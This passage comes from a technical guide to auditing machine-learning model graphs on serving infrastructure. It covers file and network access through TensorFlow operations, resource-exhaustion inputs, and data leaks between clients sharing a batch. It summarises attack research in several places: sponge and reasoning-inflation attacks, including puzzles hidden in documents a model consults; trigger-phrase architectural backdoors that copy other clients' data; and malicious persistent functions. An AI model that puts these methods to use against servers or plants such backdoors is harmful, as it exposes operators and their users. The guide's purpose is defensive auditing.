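A graph can use the network even if it has no operation for doing so. TensorFlow's *tf.io.gfile.GFile* explains that TensorFlow has a common interface for several file systems. Paths that begin with gs:// lead to Google Cloud Storage, and those that begin with hdfs:// lead to the Hadoop Distributed File System, which spreads files over many machines. ReadFile uses this interface, so it can cause network traffic as follows:

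1. ReadFile receives a path that begins with gs://.
2. TensorFlow uses this prefix to select its code for Google Cloud Storage.
3. That code sends a request over the network, using the server's credentials if it has any.
4. The reply comes back, and ReadFile outputs the contents as a string, just as it would for a local file.

WriteFile works in the same way but sends data out. A client who controls the path might therefore be able to read files in the company's private storage, or make the server contact machines that outsiders cannot reach. Even a client who controls only a file's contents may be sending them to another machine. Ruling out debugging operations and remote procedure calls does not rule out network use.

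The remote file systems available depend on the TensorFlow version and the packages installed with it. In February 2021, *Deprecate s3 file system* (Tang, 2021) began phasing out built-in support for Amazon's S3 storage and directed users to an add-on, TensorFlow I/O. According to the add-on's own description, reproduced in Cloudsmith's package listing *tensorflow-io-gcs-filesystem*, it also supports HTTP and HTTPS, so an ordinary web address can serve as a path. Support for Google Cloud Storage was installed with TensorFlow by default until version 2.20, released in August 2025, made it an optional package (TensorFlow, 2025).

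Installing a new package can therefore widen what an old graph can reach. If an operator adds TensorFlow I/O for one model, every other model in the same process could then open web addresses through ReadFile. The auditor can check for this with TensorFlow's *tf.io.gfile.get_registered_schemes*, which lists the prefixes that TensorFlow recognizes, including those from add-ons. But the list applies only to the Python process that calls the function. ModelServer is a separate program, and its builders may have included different file systems.

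Some remote files have ordinary paths because the operating system can present a network file system as a local folder. W3Cschool's *Adding a Custom Filesystem Plugin*, a copy of an older TensorFlow guide, notes that TensorFlow can work with such a file system. Nothing in the graph or the list of prefixes would reveal this, so the auditor has to find out which folders on the server are on other machines.

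Constant paths avoid most of these problems, because the auditor can read the prefix in the graph and look up the folder on the server. If a graph adds a client's text to the end of a fixed local path, the client cannot choose the prefix, because the prefix must be at the start of the path. The client might still reach a network folder by moving up through parent folders.

### Two studies of TensorFlow's capabilities

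TensorFlow has thousands of functions, and many have names that do not suggest access to files or the network. Two groups of researchers have therefore used language models to search for functions with such access. Both were studying what a malicious supplier could do, but their findings also help an auditor check an honest supplier's model.

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first identified the TensorFlow 2.15.0 functions that are *persistent*, meaning that their effects remain in a saved model. The distinction matters because much of TensorFlow runs only while a developer is building or training a model. They then used a language model to analyze what the persistent functions could do and sort them by capability.

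The researchers found 1,083 persistent functions with five main capabilities. They used 20 of them to build models that carried out four kinds of attack: leaking files, exposing the machine's network address, running arbitrary code and opening a command shell. The scanners they tested detected none of the attacks.

The researchers chose the 20 functions for their attacks, and some of the other 1,063 may have similar capabilities. The total counts programmers' functions, which do not always correspond one to one with graph operations. An auditor can treat the 20 as a starting point for a list of operations to investigate, but not as the complete list.

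Nabeel and Starov, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an agent to study TensorFlow 2.18.0. A language model works through the source code and chooses one of four tools at each step. One tool finds functions that remain in a saved model, and another assesses whether they could read files, write files, send data or receive it. The other two search TensorFlow's documentation and the web. The agent then produces a report that groups the functions by capability, with sample code for each.

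Nabeel and Starov found that the language model sometimes struggled to write working code, because people rarely use these functions and there are few examples to learn from. They recommend that a person check the code. They also checked by hand the seven functions in their published list, which is a selection of what the agent found:

| Capability | Functions in the list |
|---|---|
| Reading files | FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2, InitializeTableFromTextFile |
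| Writing files | SaveSlices, PrintV2 |
| Receiving data | rpc_client |
| Sending data | rpc_call, DebugIdentity |

TensorFlow's documentation supports most of this list. According to the documentation, SaveSlices saves parts of tensors to disk, and the printing and debugging operations can both write outside the graph. But even the checked list is imprecise in places. FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 divides a file of any format into records of a fixed number of bytes, but the list describes it as reading a CSV file, a common format for tables. An auditor who relied on that description might wrongly conclude that the operation could only read tables.

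The two malicious models that Nabeel and Starov present as demonstrations may not work as described in a process that did not create them. Both call back into Python, and TensorFlow's documentation indicates that a saved graph does not include the body of the Python function it calls. This does not weaken the list, since each operation on it has the capability whether or not a particular attack succeeds.

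The two studies assume that an attacker needs both a way to read data and a way to send it somewhere. A hostile client of a public server needs only a way to read data, because the server's reply can carry it. ReadFile alone can therefore disclose a file, even on a server that cannot open outgoing connections.

Neither list will stay complete, because developers add operations and packages can add more. The auditor therefore has to compare each list with the version the server runs. A language model can draft the new entries, and a person can check each one against the documentation and source code.

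### TorchScript, ONNX and LiteRT

TorchScript, the format for PyTorch models, has a similar problem. Its engine includes more than 2,000 built-in operations, according to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference. Zhou and Song, researchers at Alibaba Cloud, found that one of these operations, save, can write files and another, from_file, can read them.

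A PyTorch setting that is supposed to load only a model's parameters did not stop TorchScript files from running these operations, because those files took a different route through the code. Many users believed the setting protected them. The researchers confirmed that a model could execute code through two widely used tools, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The developers have since fixed the problem, but some projects required an older version of PyTorch and remained exposed. An auditor of a TorchScript model therefore has to check the PyTorch version as well as the operations in the file.

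ONNX is more restrictive. None of its standard operations read or write files, so a client cannot make a model that uses only these operations open a file. Loading an ONNX model can still cause file access, though. Large models often store their parameters in separate files, and the main file gives the path to each one, relative to its own folder. A malicious supplier could give a path that leads out of that folder. As with TensorFlow's assets, the auditor can list the paths and reject any that lead outside. Whether the runtime also checks the paths depends on its version.

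LiteRT, formerly called TensorFlow Lite, is a model format for phones and other small devices. Like ONNX, it accepts custom operations. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* explains that LiteRT supports some of TensorFlow's operations, a set of its own and any that developers define. The company's scanner flags every LiteRT model that contains a custom operation, because such an operation can run any code its developer chooses.

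A flag of this kind shows the auditor where to look, but not what the operation does. The model file contains the custom operation's name and settings, while the application that loads the model supplies the code. Two applications could attach different code to the same name. The auditor therefore needs the source code from the application that will serve the model, and has to check it for file and network access.

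## Operations that exhaust memory, time or the server process

A graph with no file or network operations can still take a service down, because ordinary arithmetic can exceed the time and memory limits that are the second condition for a safe model. Checking operation names helps less here than it does with ReadFile or WriteFile, because most useful models contain some operations that can become slow or memory-intensive. The auditor has to work out how much time and memory a single request can use.

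### When an input value sets the size of an output

The Tile operation repeats an array. According to TensorFlow's *tf.tile* documentation, each dimension of the output is as long as the same dimension of the input multiplied by a repeat count. For example, repeating the row (a, b, c, d) twice gives a row of eight elements. The repeat counts are also an input, so a graph can take them from the client.

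Suppose a model accepts a row of 1,024 four-byte numbers and a count, and repeats the row that many times. The row takes up 4,096 bytes. With a count of 10, the output takes up about 41 KB. With a count of one million, it needs:

1,024 numbers × 4 bytes × 1,000,000 = 4,096,000,000 bytes, or about 4.1 GB

Both requests are the same size, because the count takes four bytes whatever its value. A limit on request size therefore doesn't help here, although it was enough to protect the five-node graph.

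The developer can fix this by making the graph check the count before Tile runs. If honest clients never need more than 100 copies, the graph can reject any larger count, which keeps the output below 410 KB. Tile has to depend on the check in the graph, or it may allocate the memory first, even if the check comes earlier in the source code. A simpler method is to pass the count through a Minimum operation that replaces anything above 100 with 100. Tile then has to wait for that result, but a client who asks for 200 copies gets 100 and no error message.

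If the client can set counts for several dimensions, the bound has to apply to their product, because two counts of 1,000 make a million copies.

Fill, Range and the image-resizing operations carry the same risk. Fill creates an array of a requested shape, Range creates a sequence up to a requested number, and resizing produces an image of a requested width and height. As with file paths, the auditor traces the size back to its source. A constant size is safe if it is small enough, but a size taken from client input needs an upper bound.

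### Loops that run as long as the client likes

TensorFlow's documentation for `tf.while_loop` includes an example function that adds up the squares of the whole numbers below n. The developer writes an ordinary Python `while` statement, and TensorFlow converts it into a loop in the graph. If an exported model took n from the client as a 32-bit integer, the client could request 2.1 billion repetitions, which would take about 36 minutes at a million per second.

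TensorFlow's loop operation has no maximum number of repetitions by default. If a developer sets one, TensorFlow adds it to the loop's stopping condition. The auditor checks that the client cannot change the maximum, then multiplies it by the resources one repetition uses.

That multiplication fails if the repetitions become more expensive. In another of TensorFlow's examples, a loop starts with an array of two rows and joins the array to a copy of itself each time. Each row holds two four-byte numbers:

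| Repetitions | Rows | Memory for the array |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 16 KB |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | 17 MB |
| 30 | 2,147,483,648 | 17 GB |

Even a maximum of 30 repetitions would not protect most servers from this loop. By default, TensorFlow also allows up to ten repetitions of a loop to overlap when they do not need each other's results, so a cautious estimate of a loop's temporary memory is ten times what one repetition uses.

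### Small inputs that expand

Some graphs accept compressed data and expand it. TensorFlow's *tf.io.decode_compressed* takes three arguments: the compressed strings, the compression type and an optional name. None of them limits the size of the result.

The theoretical maximum expansion for the common zlib format is 1,032 to 1, according to zlib's *Technical Details*. At that ratio, a 4 MB string could expand to about 4.1 GB, as much as in the tile example. In one test, a 50 MB file of zeros shrank to about 49 KB. Typical data shrinks only two to five times, so tests with normal requests would not reveal the worst case.

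The auditor can use the compressed string's length to calculate an upper bound on the decompressed size. If the graph rejects strings longer than 100 KB, the result cannot exceed about 103 MB. If the graph decompresses that result again, the final output can, in the worst case, be more than a million times the size of the original string. It is safer to decompress the data in a separate program that stops when the output reaches a set size.

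Images can expand in the same way, because PNG files use this compression too. A single-color image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels might be one or two megabytes as a file. It takes up 1.2 GB when decoded at three bytes per pixel, and 4.8 GB once the graph converts it to four-byte numbers, as image classifiers usually do. TensorFlow's security policy lists PNG as a safe format, but that doesn't limit the size of an image. The width and height are at the start of a PNG file, so a program in front of the server can reject large images without decoding them.

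### Costs that grow faster than the input

Doubling the length of an input can more than double the time or memory needed to process it. The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind most language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compares them with one another in a step called attention.

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation needed to read L tokens as roughly L²d + Ld², where d is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. Doubling the length of a short text about doubles the computation because the second term dominates, but for long texts the first term dominates and doubling the length nearly quadruples it. If d is 4,096, a text of 32,768 tokens takes about 230 times as much computation as one of 1,024 tokens, though it is only 32 times as long. The formula leaves out constant factors,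 so it describes how computation grows with length but cannot predict a time in seconds.

Memory can grow even faster, because a simple attention graph stores an array with a four-byte number for every pair of tokens. The array takes 4.2 MB for 1,024 tokens and 4.3 GB for 32,768, and a model usually computes several in parallel. Newer kernels avoid storing the whole array, so the auditor has to check which operation the graph uses. The fix in either case is to limit the input length.

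### Operations that stop or block the server

A few operations threaten the server without using many resources. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.Abort* describes an operation whose only purpose is to end the process. One of its settings makes the process exit normally rather than with an error signal, so a monitor that restarts the server only after errors might leave it down. No public model needs this operation, so the auditor can reject any graph that contains it. Assert, which developers use for checks such as the limit on Tile, normally ends only the request when a check fails.

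Queue operations can make a request wait forever. If a graph tries to take an item from an empty queue, it waits until something adds one. The waiting request uses almost no processor time, but it takes up server capacity, and enough such requests can prevent the server from handling others.

Mutable lookup tables can exhaust memory more slowly. If every request adds a 1 KB entry and nothing removes it, a server that handles 1,000 requests per second accumulates about 86 GB per day. Each request adds little data, so the auditor also has to look for anything that grows across requests.

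Kernel bugs, which a graph audit does not cover, can also crash a server. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* describes a model with a single, ordinary layer that crashed when given an input with a dimension of zero.

### Working out the largest possible arrays

The auditor can find most memory problems by calculating the largest size of every array in the graph:

1. Give each input the largest shape that a client may send.
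2. Follow the graph in order of execution and apply each operation's shape rule. For example, the product of an a × b matrix and a b × c matrix is an a × c matrix.
3. Multiply the number of values in each array by the bytes per value.
4. Add up the arrays that can be in memory at the same time. Adding up all of them is easier and errs on the safe side.
5. Multiply the total by the number of requests the server runs at once, and add the memory for the model's parameters.

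Take a text classifier that accepts up to 32 texts of 512 tokens each. It represents each token by 768 numbers and makes 12 attention comparisons side by side. Its main arrays have the following maximum sizes:

| Array | Largest shape | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifiers | 32 × 512 | 66 KB |
| Token representations | 32 × 512 × 768 | 50 MB |
| Attention comparisons | 32 × 12 × 512 × 512 | 403 MB |
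| One summary per text | 32 × 768 | 98 KB |
| Scores for two labels | 32 × 2 | 256 bytes |

Attention takes up most of the memory. Raising the maximum length to 2,048 tokens would increase the memory needed for its comparisons 16-fold, to 6.4 GB. The auditor can bound the running time in the same way, by counting multiplications instead of bytes.

Signatures often leave the size of a dimension open, such as the number of images in a request to MobileNet. The auditor then has to choose a maximum, and the graph or the server has to enforce it. Even if the signature fixes the size, it is worth sending an oversized array to check that the server rejects it.

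Operations whose output shape depends on the data make the calculation harder. Some still have an obvious bound. For example, an operation that removes duplicates cannot return more values than it received. But if the client supplies the repeat count for Tile, the output size has no useful bound unless the graph checks that count.

Loops are difficult for a similar reason. TensorFlow requires an array to keep its shape from one repetition to the next unless the developer relaxes the rule, as in the doubling example. If the shapes are fixed, the auditor can bound the memory for these arrays without knowing how often the loop runs. The auditor cannot do this if a dimension was unknown when the loop began, or if the loop collects results in a TensorArray, a list that can grow with each repetition. The running time always depends on the number of repetitions.

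Language models generate text in a loop of this kind. Each iteration adds a token, and the loop ends when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a maximum length. The prompt's length does not determine the reply's length, so the auditor has to assume that every reply reaches the maximum.

### How expensive a crafted input can be

Hostile clients can send *sponge examples*, which are inputs crafted to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts the original experiments, which increased the energy use and response time of language models by a factor of about 30. One input to a commercial translation service raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

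*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that searching for such inputs can take prohibitively long for an attacker who can only send queries, partly because the target slows down as the inputs improve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, found that most research assumes access to the model's internals. This assumption is realistic when an operator serves a published model, since attackers can download it too.

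Recent attacks target reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Chatter Attack* (2026), Miao, Cao and colleagues added crafted text to school mathematics problems and measured the length of the replies. One small model's average reply grew 31.5 times, from 424 tokens to 13,346, and its average time rose from 5 seconds to 105. Two larger models were less vulnerable, with increases of about 3 and 8 times.

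Hostile text can come from outside material that the model consults, such as web pages and code, as well as from the client. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid puzzles in such material, and models wrote up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens on a set of reading questions. They still answered correctly, so an honest user might notice only the delay. An operator whose model reads outside documents has to treat them as untrusted input.

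Liu and colleagues simulated the effect of hostile requests on other clients. Hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic, and the server limited replies to about 32,000 tokens. They took 64.3% of the computing time, about 16 times as much per request as ordinary ones, and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else.

*FragToken* (2026) argues that ordinary traffic dilutes the effect of such attacks when it makes up most of the total. This is partly right. If a hostile request takes 16 times as much work as an ordinary one, a 10% share of hostile requests makes the total work about 2.5 times as large, but a 1% share adds only 15%. Requests can still be delayed when the average work rises only slightly, because clients share the same processors. Miao and colleagues found that a 1% share was enough to make response times fluctuate noticeably.

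### Limits outside the graph

If an auditor cannot derive an acceptable bound from the graph, the operator has to impose one from outside. Each of the usual limits leaves a gap:

| Limit | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request size | Costs that grow with the input | A small count that sets a large output |
| Time limit | Endless loops and waits | A sudden demand for memory |
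| Memory quota | The server's effect on the rest of the machine | The loss of the server itself |
| Rate limit | Floods of requests | One very expensive request |
| Automatic restart | The length of an outage | Requests in progress, and repeated crashes |

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends stopping any request whose energy use or running time passes a set threshold. The limit must stop the graph from running, not just end the wait for a reply. NVIDIA's model server, Triton, lets operators set a maximum queue length and a time-out for queued requests, but this time-out does not stop a request that is already running. Operators can test a time limit with a deliberately slow model.

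A memory quota on the model server protects other programs on the machine, but Linux often enforces the quota by killing the server process when it exceeds the limit, which cuts off every client. If reloading the models takes a minute, a client who can crash the server with one request can keep it down by sending one request per minute.

Miao and colleagues compared several defenses on a test server for a language model. They measured the average number of requests in progress, which rises when the server cannot keep up:

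| Situation | Requests in progress |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 2.2 |
| Attack, no defense | 17.4 |
| Attack, limit on reply length | 6.2 |
| Attack, monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 |
| Attack, blocking the attacker's one network address | 7.4 |
| Attack, detection of repetitive replies | 9.1 |
| Attack, rate limit per user | 16.4 |
| Attack, blocking addresses when the attacker changes them | 19.3 |

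Limits on the resources each request could use worked much better than the limit on the number of requests. The rate limit's small benefit may be due to chance, since blocking addresses that kept changing did slightly worse than no defense. None of the defenses brought the server back to normal. A limit on reply length also cuts off honest users who need long answers, so the operator has to decide how much of the worst case to accept.

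### Who is responsible for preventing exhaustion

TensorFlow's developers do not consider it a vulnerability in TensorFlow when a correctly working operation exhausts resources. The example in their earlier security policy was a badly designed graph in which Tile tries to allocate more memory than the machine has. TensorFlow should then return an error and exit cleanly. If the surrounding system is not prepared for this and an attacker can use it to deny service, the vulnerability is in that system.

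In the current policy, TensorFlow's developers take the same view of a model that brings down a whole server. They point out that models can exhaust resources in many ways and that remedies exist, such as rate limits, access control lists and monitors that restart broken servers. None of these remedies restricts the resources that a single request from an authorized client can use.

Their position is reasonable for a framework. A request for 4 GB may be an attack on a public classifier but routine in a training program, and Tile cannot distinguish the two. The operator, who runs the surrounding system, therefore has to supply the missing bound rather than wait for a patch.

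The developers have made exceptions. In 2022 they promised to fix ThreadPoolHandle, an operation that creates a group of worker threads. According to DevGuard's *PYSEC-2022-56* (2022), the operation checked that the requested number of threads was not negative but set no upper limit, so a large number could exhaust the server's memory. The flaw resembles an unchecked count in Tile, but the developers considered this missing check a fault in the operation itself.

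Companies that sell a complete service are less able to pass on the responsibility. In advisory ESA-2026-43, Elastic (2026) warned that a crafted machine learning request could make Elasticsearch, its search engine, use so much memory that the machine became unavailable. OSV's *CVE-2026-56149* (2026) dates the vulnerability's publication to 1 July. Elastic found the flaw itself, according to MITRE's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling in Elasticsearch* (2026), which also records a US government assessment that found no exploitation.

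The harmful request required an account with permission to create or manage trained models, so an ordinary client could not send it. Elastic rated the flaw as medium severity, at 4.9 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and none on the confidentiality or integrity of data. It affected versions 8.0.0 to 8.19.16, 9.0.0 to 9.3.5 and 9.4.0 to 9.4.2. Elastic fixed it in 8.19.17, 9.3.6 and 9.4.3 but offered no workaround, so operators who cannot upgrade have to be especially careful about whom they allow to manage models.

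## Leaks between clients whose requests share a batch

A graph that contains only arithmetic and stays within its time and memory limits can still leak one client's data to another when the server runs their requests as one batch. This happens if an operation combines values from different clients' rows, for example by subtracting the average of all rows from each row.

### Non-interference

Within a batch, the requirement that a safe model keep its clients separate is called *non-interference*: each client's output depends on no other client's input. Suppose two clients share a batch and send x₁ and x₂, and let f₁(x₁, x₂) be the part of the output that the server returns to client 1. Non-interference requires that

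f₁(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁, x₂′)

for every x₁ and for any two inputs, x₂ and x₂′, that client 2 could send. The same has to be true for client 2 with the roles reversed. If the equation holds, client 1 cannot learn anything about client 2's data from the answer, and client 2 cannot alter the answer that client 1 gets.

An auditor can test for interference by sending the same request in several batches, with different other requests in each. If the answer changes by more than a rounding error, the graph leaks. An unchanged answer does not rule out leaks with other requests that the auditor did not try.

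### One scale for the whole batch

*Quantization*, a common way to make models smaller and faster, can accidentally break non-interference. It replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. To convert the numbers, the graph needs a *scale*, the size of the step between adjacent values. In dynamic quantization, the graph calculates the scale from the data it receives.

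ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* describes an operation that does this. It finds the largest and smallest values in its input, extends the range to include 0 if necessary, and divides the range into 255 steps:

scale = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

The operation calculates a single scale for the whole array, even if the rows belong to different clients. It then divides every value by that scale, rounds the result to a whole number and adds an offset so that the results run from 0 to 255.

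Suppose client 1 sends the row (−1, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 1). If the request runs alone, the scale is 2/255, or about 0.008. If client 2 is in the same batch and one of its values is 100, the scale is 101/255, or about 0.4. The table shows what three of client 1's values become after rounding, converted back to ordinary numbers:

| Client 1's value | Alone | In a batch with client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.502 | −0.396 |
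| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.298 | 0.396 |

The range from −1 to 1 has 256 possible values when client 1 is alone and only seven when client 2 is present. Client 2 therefore makes client 1's answer less accurate, and a hostile client could do so on purpose. Client 1 may also learn something about client 2. If client 1 can tell from the output that 0.1 became 0, the scale must have been more than 0.2, so the batch's values must have spanned more than 51. Client 1's own values span only 2, so another client's values must have widened the range.

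In a real model, the operation usually rounds intermediate results rather than the clients' raw numbers, and each client sees only the final output. This makes it harder to infer another client's data, but the output still depends on that data.

The problem can also occur outside ONNX. *Online Quantization*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a popular language model server, describes a setting that uses one scale for a whole array of intermediate results. If the array holds several clients' tokens, they all share that scale. On some GPUs, the same setting uses a separate scale for each token in certain layers, so one client's request could affect another's results on one machine but not on another.

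There are several ways to remove the shared scale:

| Remedy | Why it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scale when converting the model | The scale no longer depends on requests | Lower accuracy, especially for unusual inputs |
| Use a separate scale for each row, token or small block within a token | No scale covers two clients' data | More scales to calculate |
| Quantize only the parameters | The graph does not round clients' data to 8 bits | Less of the speed gain |
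| Turn off batching between clients | Each array holds one client's data | Much less efficient use of GPUs |

TensorFlow's *Faster Dynamically Quantized Inference with XNNPack* (2024) explains that developers can fix the scale in advance by running the model on representative examples and recording the range of its intermediate values. Dynamic quantization is more accurate because it fits the scale to the data, but when it fits one scale to a whole batch, one client's inputs can affect another client's outputs.

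### Experts with limited room

Some language models link clients by accident in another way. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, certain layers each contain several subnetworks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but a popular expert may receive far more tokens than the others. Many implementations therefore limit how many tokens each expert processes from one batch. Tokens that arrive after an expert is full go to a different expert or skip that step.

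*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) gives a small example. Two clients send two tokens each, and all four tokens are meant for the same expert, which has room for two. The model assigns tokens in batch order, so the first client's tokens fill the expert and the second client's tokens cannot use it. The second client's answer therefore depends on the first client's request.

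The researchers tested this on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model with eight experts per layer. They put the question "1+1=" at the end of a batch with seven hostile prompts and limited each expert to 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. Mixtral sets no such limit by default, and the attack needs one. The researchers also controlled the order of the batch and every other prompt in it, which a client of a public server could rarely do.

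Removing the limit eliminates this dependence, but the server then uses its hardware less efficiently. Putting requests in random order makes an attack harder but doesn't eliminate the dependence. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that a related method, in which each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, can leak another client's prompt, though only under strong assumptions about what the attacker controls.

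### Graphs altered to copy data

A malicious supplier can link clients much more directly. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change a graph before the operator deploys it. The attacker might publish models, work for the operator or run the hosting service. Later, the attacker sends requests as an ordinary client, and these share batches with other clients' requests.

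The altered graph behaves normally until a request contains a secret phrase. It then copies data from one position in the batch to another. Depending on how the graph was altered, the attacker can receive another client's answer, replace it or steer it in a chosen direction. The researchers could also recover a client's question by making the model repeat it.

Reading the graph by hand is unlikely to reveal the change. Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, has more than 4,000 operations, and the researchers needed only 19 more to add two of their attacks. The additions took up 8 KB in a 5.7 GB model. Searching for operations with dangerous names would not find them either, because many legitimate models use the same operations to move data. Tests of the model's answers would miss the change unless one of them included the secret phrase.

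### How the Batch Isolation Checker works

Küchler and colleagues built a tool, the Batch Isolation Checker, that tries to prove non-interference from the graph alone. It does not look for suspicious patterns. Instead, it works out which clients could influence each number in the output, so it can find accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. It has three stages:

1. The checker gives each client a number as a label. For every array in the graph, it creates a *shadow array* of the same shape, which records whose data could have influenced each element. It fills the input's shadow array with the clients' labels and marks the model's parameters as belonging to nobody.
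2. It goes through the graph and applies a rule for each operation, which calculates the output's shadow array from those of the inputs.
3. It compares the labels on the final output with the expected ones. If every element in client 1's part of the output has only label 1, and the same is true for the other clients, the graph passes.

For each element, the checker stores a set of flags, the smallest label and the largest label. This is enough because it only has to determine whether the element depends on no client, one client or several. Storing a complete list of clients instead could take 128 bits per element for a batch of 128 clients, and large models have enormous numbers of elements.

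| Triple | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (none, +∞, −∞) | A fixed value that depends on no client, such as a parameter |
| (random, +∞, −∞) | A random value that depends on no client |
| (none, 3, 3) | A value that depends only on client 3 |
| (none, 1, 3) | A value that depends on clients 1 and 3, and possibly on client 2 |

When an operation combines two values, the checker merges their flags, keeps the smaller of the two minimum labels and keeps the larger of the two maximum labels. In symbols, where ⋆ stands for this combining rule:

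(F, a, b) ⋆ (G, c, d) = (F ∪ G, min(a, c), max(b, d))

The infinities ensure that combining a client's label with a parameter's leaves the client's label unchanged. For example, combining (none, 3, 3) with (none, +∞, −∞) gives (none, 3, 3), because 3 is smaller than +∞ and larger than −∞. Combining the labels of clients 1 and 3 gives (none, 1, 3). The result doesn't show whether client 2 was also involved, but the element has already failed the check.

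Once the smallest and largest labels differ, no later step can make them equal again, so the checker cannot miss a mixture, but it can report false positives. For example, if a graph added client 2's number to client 1's and then subtracted it, the result would not depend on client 2 in exact arithmetic, but the checker would still report a leak.

The rules for most operations are simple:

| Kind of operation | Examples | Rule for the labels |
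|---|---|---|
| Changes each element separately | Sine, setting negative numbers to zero | Copy the labels |
| Combines matching elements of two arrays | Addition | Combine the two labels at each position |
| Reduces many elements to one | Maximum, matrix product, convolution | Combine the labels of all the elements used |
| Rearranges an array | Reshape, Flatten | Rearrange the shadow array in the same way |
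| Selects or overwrites elements by position | Gather, Scatter | Apply a special rule for that operation |

Operations that select elements by position need special rules because their effect depends on another input that gives the positions. If a constant in the graph always selects the first row, the checker can copy that row's labels. If the position is random, the checker has to assume it could be any row, which is why the random flag exists. The checker also has to count influence through a choice. If client 1's data determines which of two constants client 2 receives, client 2's answer depends on client 1, even though the graph copies none of client 1's numbers.

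### Two clients by hand

The five-node graph, which multiplies each row by a constant column and adds 4, is small enough to check by hand. Client 1's two numbers start with the triple (none, 1, 1), and client 2's with (none, 2, 2). The constants start with (none, +∞, −∞).

To calculate client 1's part of the matrix product, the graph uses both numbers in client 1's row and both numbers in the constant column. The checker combines their four triples:

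(none, 1, 1) ⋆ (none, 1, 1) ⋆ (none, +∞, −∞) ⋆ (none, +∞, −∞) = (none, 1, 1)

The same calculation for client 2 gives (none, 2, 2). Adding the constant 4 changes neither triple, so both clients' outputs have only the expected label, and the graph passes. The calculation doesn't use the numbers the clients sent, so the result holds for any values they could send in two rows of two numbers.

Now suppose a developer makes the graph faster by inserting dynamic quantization before the matrix product:

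| Step | Triple for client 1's row | Triple for client 2's row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (none, 1, 1) | (none, 2, 2) |
| Largest and smallest values in the array | (none, 1, 2), shared | (none, 1, 2), shared |
| Scale | (none, 1, 2), shared | (none, 1, 2), shared |
| Each input value, divided by the scale and rounded | (none, 1, 2) | (none, 1, 2) |
| Matrix product | (none, 1, 2) | (none, 1, 2) |
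| Addition of 4 | (none, 1, 2) | (none, 1, 2) |
| Expected at the output | (none, 1, 1) | (none, 2, 2) |

The labels mix when the graph computes the largest value across both rows. Every later step uses the shared scale, so both outputs fail. If the developer gives each row its own scale, client 1's largest and smallest values come only from client 1's row, and the graph passes again.

### A survey of 1,680 model files

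Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. They took all 519 repositories with permissive licenses, which gave them 1,680 distinct files and about a terabyte of data:

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks within a batch | 361 | 21% |
| Leak found | 269 | 16% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 63% |

The researchers traced the leaks to DynamicQuantizeLinear. Since developers use this operation to make models faster, the leaks were probably accidents, and Küchler and colleagues note that they may be difficult to exploit. But an operator who put one of these files on a public server and turned on batching would be running a model that leaked data between clients, probably without knowing it.

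Of the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked. That rate is not a good estimate for models in general, because the researchers deliberately chose 8-bit and 16-bit versions of each model, and the 8-bit ones are more likely to contain the faulty operation.

A missing verdict does not suggest that a file is dangerous. A file could drop out at any of several points before the checker reached a result:

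- It failed ONNX's own test for valid models.
- The researchers could not determine a fixed size for every array in the graph.
- The model did not use batching, or it was unclear which dimension of its inputs and outputs separated the clients.
- The graph contained an operation for which the checker had no rule.

Some of these problems come from analyzing large numbers of other people's models. ONNX files often leave dimensions unspecified, so the researchers had to guess sizes from the input names and check special cases by hand. An operator normally knows what each input means and which sizes the server will accept. A missing rule is harder to fix, because someone has to write it or the developer has to replace the operation.

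The analysis took less than 30 minutes even for the largest models, on a machine with 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. The operator can run it before deployment, so it does not slow down requests.

### Shapes and unsupported graphs

Each proof applies to one fixed set of input sizes. A malicious supplier could build a graph that copies data only when the batch has a particular size, so the operator has to check every size the server will run. A text classifier that accepts up to 32 texts of up to 512 tokens has 16,384 possible combinations of batch size and text length, and checking them at half an hour each would take almost a year. If the server pads its batches to one of four sizes and its texts to one of four lengths, it has only 16 combinations, which would take at most eight hours to check.

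The checker cannot handle graphs whose array sizes depend on clients' data, and it does not support every ONNX operation. It also assumes that the graph keeps no data between requests. A TensorFlow graph can break this assumption by writing to a variable or a lookup table, and the auditor then has to look for leaks between batches as well as within them.

An operator who serves a SavedModel could convert it to ONNX and check the result, but the proof would cover the converted file rather than the graph that ModelServer runs. An auditor can also apply the labeling rules to the original graph by hand, looking mainly for operations that combine values from different rows of the batch. Batch normalization is a common example. During training, it adjusts each value using the average of the batch, but in service it should use averages stored with the parameters. If a developer exports the training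 version by mistake, each client's results depend on the other requests in the batch.

### Rounding in the kernels

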